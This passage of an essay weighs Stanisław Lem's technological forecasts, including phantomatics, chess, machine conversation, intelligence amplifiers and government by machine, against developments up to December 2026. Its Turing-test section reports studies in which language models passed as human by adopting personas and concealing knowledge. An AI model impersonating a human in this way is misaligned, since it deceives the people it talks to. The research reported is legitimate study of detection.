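The scratch is much like Lem's sticking desk drawer, which the wife explained away with a story about the carpenter. The machine does not need data about the damage beforehand if it can generate a plausible explanation afterward. People also overlook a great deal, sometimes even large changes in a scene, a failure psychologists call change blindness. But a customer who has paid for an illusion may be looking for faults, and anyone would worry after ten such explanations in an evening, though not after one.

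A machine could also learn some of the user's expectations without reading his mind, as it does when Lem's user confides in a friend. A user who bends down to look for a scratch reveals that he expects one, and roughly where. People infer one another's beliefs from such clues every day, and fortune-tellers do it professionally. Livingston is right that nobody could compile a complete record of a person's beliefs, but the machine needs only those that come up during the session. It could also take the user somewhere he has never been, such as a pharaoh's throne room, where he wouldn't expect to find a particular scratch.

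The objection is much stronger for people whom the user knows well. The user will shrug if John's CD player looks wrong, but will find it harder to excuse John's forgetting a holiday they spent together or laughing at the wrong jokes. To simulate a friend, the machine must imitate a competent speaker who also shares a past with the user. This doesn't make phantomatics impossible, but simulating a visit to John is far harder than simulating a trip to ancient Egypt among strangers.

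### Lem's admission

In the 1990s Lem wrote a series of essays for the computer monthly *PC Magazine*, and in 1996 he collected some of them in *Tajemnica chińskiego pokoju* ("The Mystery of the Chinese Room"). In one of these, "Fantomatyka", he partly retreated from his 1991 article, writing that he had "sinned with triumphalism" in it. Majewski reports that he blamed the media's enthusiasm for carrying him away. Lem now compared phantomatics to a new Mercedes and virtual reality to the steam-powered three-wheeler that the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769. Kolwas adds that Lem described virtual reality as embryonic.

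With this comparison, Lem withdraws his statement that indistinguishable stimuli had "already happened" and concedes the main point of Kołakowski's letter. But the comparison is still flattering. Cugnot's wagon was a real vehicle, and cars did eventually follow, so anyone who accepts the analogy has already accepted that perfect phantomatics will come, which Lem could not know in 1996. He could have used the analogy to make a more modest point against Livingston, that the perfect machine need not be an improved helmet, just as the Mercedes does not run on steam.

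Lem still considered the philosophical puzzle unsolved. In a later essay that Smuszkiewicz quotes, from the 1999 collection *Bomba megabitowa*, he says he cannot name a universal way to be certain that one has left the invented world. He grants that somebody might develop tricks for escaping such traps, but he expects this only to start a series of duels between the faked world and the authentic one.

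The same collection lists possible phantomatic experiences, such as strolling on the Acropolis, descending into the crater of Etna, having a romance with Cleopatra or fighting Attila the Hun. Lem says that walks on the Acropolis have already taken place, but he doesn't say this of the others. The romance with Cleopatra is much like the session with Garbo that Kołakowski asked for, so by this time the two men largely agreed about what the machines could not yet do.

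Lem had also become gloomier about technology in general. In 1991 he had treated the arrival of virtual reality mainly as a victory over a critic, but *Tajemnica chińskiego pokoju* defines a "technological trap" as a technology whose harm people do not notice at first and cannot reverse once it has spread.

The title of the 1996 book refers to a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but Searle argues that he still understands nothing, so a computer that follows a program need not understand anything either. Lem's gramophone of 1964 also answered without understanding, but Lem thought a suitable question would expose it, whereas Searle assumes that no question will expose the man. The difference between understanding and a flawless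 imitation of it hardly matters for phantomatics, because a simulated Cleopatra need only answer as the real one would to deceive the user.

### What was left of each case

Lem was right that Kołakowski could not dismiss the machine on philosophical grounds. Livingston explains that a philosopher's own tools, logic and the analysis of meaning, can establish only whether a described future is coherent. Whether anyone can build it depends on facts about nature and engineering, on which philosophers have no special authority. This argument weakens Kołakowski's position less than Livingston suggests, because Kołakowski's main complaint in 1964 was that Lem wrote about remote fantasies as if they were within reach. That judgement requires no philosophy, and it was still correct about the perfect illusion in 1996.

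Kolwas defends Lem with the Polish philosopher Tadeusz Czeżowski's distinction between things that exist only in thought and real things, which may be either actual or possible. Kołakowski put the machines of *Summa Technologiae* among things that exist only in thought, while Lem regarded them as real possibilities. Kolwas thinks that virtual reality, even in its early form, settles the matter in Lem's favour. It does settle it for machines that respond to their users with artificial sights and sounds, but it is only encouraging evidence that a perfect illusion is possible.

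Lem's claim that technology had invaded philosophy is harder to judge, because philosophers do not agree on what a perfect illusion would show. Lem assumed that a person inside one is deceived about nearly everything. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects this sceptical reading and defends "virtual realism", which holds that virtual things are real, though made of something other than we supposed. Lipski's article, *The Metaphysics of Stanisław Lem's Phantomatic Worlds*, applies Chalmers's reasoning to phantomatics. The reasoning is most persuasive when applied to people who have spent their whole lives in such a world, since their word "tree" has only ever referred to the trees there. Lem's customer came in from the street, and if he believes that the attendant has shown him out when he is still in the machine, he is wrong. But even a perfect machine would not settle the argument between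 Chalmers and the sceptic, and to that extent Kołakowski was right that the old questions of philosophy would remain.

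## The forecasts against the machines built from 1997 to 2026

A year after Lem compared virtual reality to Cugnot's steam wagon, a computer fulfilled one of his other forecasts.

### Chess

In 1964 Lem wrote that computers would one day beat every human at chess. To confirm this, a program has to beat the best human player repeatedly. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, and one close match did not prove much. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion at the time, Vladimir Kramnik, without losing a game. Programs have since become so strong that leading players train with them and no longer play serious matches against them.

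Lem had used chess to argue that machines would eventually outwit people in conversation too. Deep Blue did little to support that argument. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and judged them by rules that its engineers had worked out with grandmasters, which were useless for conversation. AlphaZero, which the London company DeepMind presented in 2017, is closer to what Lem had in mind. It started with only the rules of the game, developed its own strategy by playing against itself, and beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

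### Conversation

A fair test of conversation is whether people who talk to a machine and a human at the same time can tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026) followed Turing's original design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages on a split screen with a human and a machine, and after five minutes had to pick the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

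Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games, more often than they picked the real people it was up against. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56 per cent, close to chance. A score near 50 per cent could also mean that the interrogators were not paying attention, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s. It was picked in 23 per cent of its games, so the interrogators could usually spot a crude machine.

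Both successful models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa to 38. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 21 per cent without it, no better than ELIZA. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires.

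These results supersede Lem's 1991 statement that no machine could reproduce a conversation with any competent speaker, but they support his reason for it, which was that ordinary talk is hard to imitate. GPT-4o knew far more facts than any undergraduate and still failed. Some of the interrogators' most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something, so a modern model has to hide much of its knowledge to pass for an ordinary person. In 1964 Lem thought Einstein would be hard to imitate and Miss World easy, but for these models it was nearly the reverse.

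The games lasted only five minutes, and half had eight messages or fewer, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes a game. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they tested its successor, GPT-5. Interrogators took it for the human in 59 per cent of games, and they were no more accurate in games with more messages. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that longer conversations do help interrogators, and reports ten tests in which they identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. ChatGPT-4 is an older model, so the two findings are compatible. The paper also proposes paying interrogators a bonus so that they take the task seriously, and Jones and Bergen agree that higher stakes, expert judges or conversations of several hours might change the result. Lem's customer has a stronger motive than a bonus, because he wants to know whether his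 life is real.

He also hears the people he talks to, and in 2025 listeners could still usually recognise a machine by its voice. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded conversations between 28 volunteers and nine voice systems, then asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the systems human in 7 to 31 per cent of the recordings, depending on the system, compared with 87 per cent for real English speakers and 70 per cent for real Chinese speakers. The systems followed the conversation almost as well as people do, but their rhythm was mechanical, they misplaced stress, and they lacked "um"s and audible breaths. Most recordings lasted less than a minute and the listeners could not ask questions, so a suspicious user would have had more chances to detect the machine, though newer systems may well do better.

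Neither experiment tested a simulated friend, the hardest case for a phantomatic machine. The nearest evidence comes from the San Diego undergraduates, who could ask each other about campus slang and places to have lunch. They did somewhat better than the online participants, but still took GPT-4.5 rather than their fellow student for the human in 69 per cent of games.

Software can often detect what people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of machine-written text, identified the human 89 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the original interrogators on the same games. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 identified the human 78 per cent of the time, but only 59 per cent when the machine had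 a persona, so personas that fool people also work on language models. This resembles the duels between the faked world and the authentic one that Lem expected in 1999. But Lem's user could not take a detector into the illusion, because the machine would also control what the detector displayed.

### The intelligence amplifier and the black box

Lem's intelligence amplifier has no agreed test, since an IQ of 10,000 does not measure anything. A reasonable substitute is whether a person working with a machine can solve a problem that has defeated everyone else, and by that standard the amplifier exists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI model,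 Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Lem's comparison of the amplifier to a crane fits the beginning of this work better than the end, because a crane does not take over from its driver partway through the job.

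Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks. The certification establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't explain how the calculations inside Claude arrived at the argument. Nobody can yet trace those calculations in full, so Claude remains a black box in Lem's sense even when its answer is certain.

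The first version of the proof had 17 million lines and would take more than six months to read at a line a second without sleep. According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version, posted on 25 November, which would take about 21 hours to read at the same pace. Reading the proof doesn't guarantee understanding it, but mathematicians can at least study the argument. Unlike Lem's man jumping over the ditch, Claude wrote down the mathematics. Lem underestimated how far a black box might be able to justify its results, at least in a field where a proof can be checked line by line.

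The web essay *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* credits him with anticipating deep learning, the method behind today's models, because he expected machine intelligence to evolve rather than follow a designer's plan. This is broadly right. Engineers set a goal, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of connections in a network until its answers improve. Unlike natural selection, the procedure usually corrects a single network instead of breeding from a population, and it was not derived from Lem's ciliates and iron powder. Lem also thought people would not know how black boxes worked, mainly because they would not need to. Many researchers now try to find out, because most of the answers people want from these machines do not come with a proof.

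Lem's reason for wanting an amplifier has held up less well. He expected a million scientific journals by 2000, but STM, the association of scientific publishers, counted about 42,500 peer-reviewed journals in 2018. Even allowing for different ways of counting, his forecast was far too high. The crisis in science that this growth was supposed to signal could still come within Lem's dates, which run to 2034, but the machines were built before it.

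### Phantomatics

Nobody has built an illusion that its user cannot detect by any means, which is what complete success would require. Lipski writes that even the most modern equipment does not imitate the world well enough to deceive anyone. The equipment has advanced much faster for some senses than for others.

The simulation of sight is the most advanced. In August 2025 Meta showed two experimental headsets, Tiramisu and Boba 3. Tiramisu displays 90 pixels per degree, more than the 60 or so that normal eyesight is usually said to resolve, but only across a field of view 33 degrees wide. Boba 3 covers 180 degrees horizontally, nearly as much as a person sees, but at about a third of Tiramisu's sharpness.

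Lem also required the machine to compose the scene as the user moved through it. In the same month Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that turns a short written description into a scene the user can walk through. It generates 24 frames a second, each based on what the user has just done. This is close to Lem's machine, which stores only a general theme, such as ancient Egypt, and generates the rest. But Genie 3 produced video for a flat screen, and its scenes stayed consistent for only a few minutes, so a user could have detected the illusion by waiting.

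Touch is much harder, because a glove can press on the fingertips but cannot hold up someone who leans on a virtual railing. Lem's original machine avoided this problem by sending signals into the nerves, and doctors have begun to do the same for patients who have lost a sense. Holz and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025 that a chip under the retina had improved the eyesight of 26 of 32 people with advanced macular degeneration. The chip lets them see simple black-and-white shapes, which is a modest start on Lem's prediction that phantomatics would give visual experience to many blind people.

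In *Science* the same year, Valle and colleagues described stimulating the touch area of the brain in people with spinal injuries, who then felt edges and movement on their hands. The experiment combines features of Lem's two kinds of phantomatics. It acts directly on the brain, like the central kind, but produces the feeling of an ordinary object, which he thought belonged to the peripheral kind. It still uses few electrodes and produces only a few sensations, far from reproducing touch across the whole body.

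Lem's forecasts about how phantomatics would be used can be judged without a perfect illusion, and their record is mixed. Pilots and surgeons train in simulators, as he expected. He also thought that only one real person could be inside a vision at a time, but people now meet in virtual surroundings every day. A machine that can respond to one user can also show that user what another is doing, so the technology never required the "total solitude" he described.

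### Virtual realism

Lem defined peripheral phantomatics as experience whose inauthenticity nobody can detect, so he assumed that such experience is inauthentic. David Chalmers disputes this assumption in his virtual realism, which Lipski applies to Lem.

Chalmers begins with someone who has lived in a computer simulation since birth. In his view, that fact concerns only what the person's world is made of. Beings outside its space and time created it, its physical processes rest on computation, and its inhabitants' minds lie outside it but interact with it. None of this rules out hands or glasses of water. Someone can know that he is reaching for a glass of water without knowing that his world is computational, just as he can without having heard of atoms.

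Chalmers makes another argument about ordinary virtual reality. Unlike a fictional stone, which cannot cause anything, a virtual stone can break a virtual mirror and affect what the user sees. A data structure in the computer causes these effects, so Chalmers identifies the virtual stone with that data structure. He concludes that the virtual stone is real, though not a stone in the usual sense.

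According to Lipski, a user who knows he is inside Lem's machine is dealing with real digital objects and need not be deceived about anything. A user who wrongly thinks he has left still has true beliefs about his past. His words also still refer to things outside the machine, although Lipski allows that after a long enough stay they might come to refer to things inside it.

This is a good objection to calling all virtual experience an illusion, but it does not help the customer who finds his office in ruins. Knowing that the explosion in front of him exists as data does not tell him whether the building in town has blown up. Lem was undecided. Lipski points out that Lem opens his discussion of phantomatics by doubting whether "illusions" is the right word. In the story *Non serviam* (1971), the narrator insists that a world inside a computer really exists for the artificial beings who live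 there, while Professor Corcoran says the opposite about the world of his electronic brains.

### Electrocracy

Lem offered government by machine as a warning, and Leś quotes his verdict that every form of social regulation by a governing machine is undesirable. No country has handed its government over to a machine, but that does not count against Lem. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but the president's decree left Rama responsible for it.

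Is the danger Lem described real? Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, find the same concern in his stories. In one, an engineer builds a gigantic thinking machine that insists two and two make seven and chases him when he insults it. Krzanowski and Polak conclude that a sufficiently complex system will always be beyond our understanding and control. A comic story cannot justify "always", but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that the difficulty lies in checking what a machine produces. People can accept a theorem from a machine they do not understand because they can check every step. Nobody has a similar check for a plan to lower the birth rate, which is why Lem's advisers failed.

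Nautilus describes a paradox in *Summa Technologiae*, where humanity can keep control of its fate only by handing power to minds it cannot understand. Lem tried to avoid this by having machines supply knowledge while people made the decisions. That division works when the knowledge is a theorem, but it is harder to maintain when the knowledge is advice people cannot evaluate.

### How the record looks

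| Forecast | Test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers beat everyone at chess | Defeat the world champion, repeatedly | Fulfilled |
| Machines hold their own in conversation | People cannot pick out the human | Fulfilled for short text chats; open for long talks, voices and friends |
| Intelligence amplifier | Solve a problem that defeated everyone | Fulfilled in mathematics |
| Black boxes | Useful results by steps nobody knows | Fulfilled, though some results come with proofs |
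| A million journals by 2000 | Count them | Failed |
| Responsive artificial sights and sounds | The scene changes with the user's actions | Fulfilled |
| Undetectable illusion | No check exposes it | Not fulfilled |
| Only one real person in a vision | Nobody can share one | Failed |
| Electrocracy | None, as it is a warning | The danger is plausible; no state has tried it |

Peter Swirski, who translated Lem's 1991 essay, distrusts scorecards of this kind. In *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet* (2022), he compares a prolific forecaster to a bad shot with a machine gun, who is bound to hit the target eventually. Admirers then replay only the hits. The science-fiction writer Marek Oramus told Culture.pl that Lem himself compared futurology to firing a machine gun in a china shop.

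Swirski accuses Lem of the same selectiveness. In three essay collections between 1996 and 2000, Lem assessed his own forecasts and, with some satisfaction, pointed out the successful ones. He was proud, for instance, that his novel *The Magellan Nebula* (1955) had described crystals that store information. But in the novel people invent them in the twenty-seventh century, and the first compact discs went on sale less than thirty years after the book came out. Lem did admit that he had been completely surprised by how fast computers developed.

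Some of Swirski's tests are too strict. He says Lem cannot have predicted cloning because Lem never mentioned an Argentine company that clones polo ponies, but a forecast of a technology does not have to name the companies that will use it. The mistakes in binary arithmetic that he finds in the novels do not affect the chapter on phantomatics either. His better point is that a forecaster who wants credit should publish definite claims with dates. Most of the successful forecasts in the table had no date, so it would have been hard to prove them wrong. Chess is a partial exception, because a permanent human advantage was a real possibility in 1964. The forecast of a million journals did have a date, and it failed.

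The claim to originality also needs qualifying, because artificial worlds were already common in science fiction, as Leś observes. He gives the example of Stanley Weinbaum's *Pygmalion's Spectacles* (1935), in which goggles provide sight, sound, taste, smell and touch, and the characters answer the person wearing them. Weinbaum described this responsive illusion almost thirty years before *Summa Technologiae*, but he did not investigate at length, as Lem did, how a user might try to get out of it.

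Swirski says no one should read Lem as a futurologist. He thinks this does Lem little harm, because Lem told him in 1992 that he cared more about mapping the conceptual limits of science and technology than about predicting the future. In the 1991 essay, however, Lem had asked readers to agree that his predictions were accurate.
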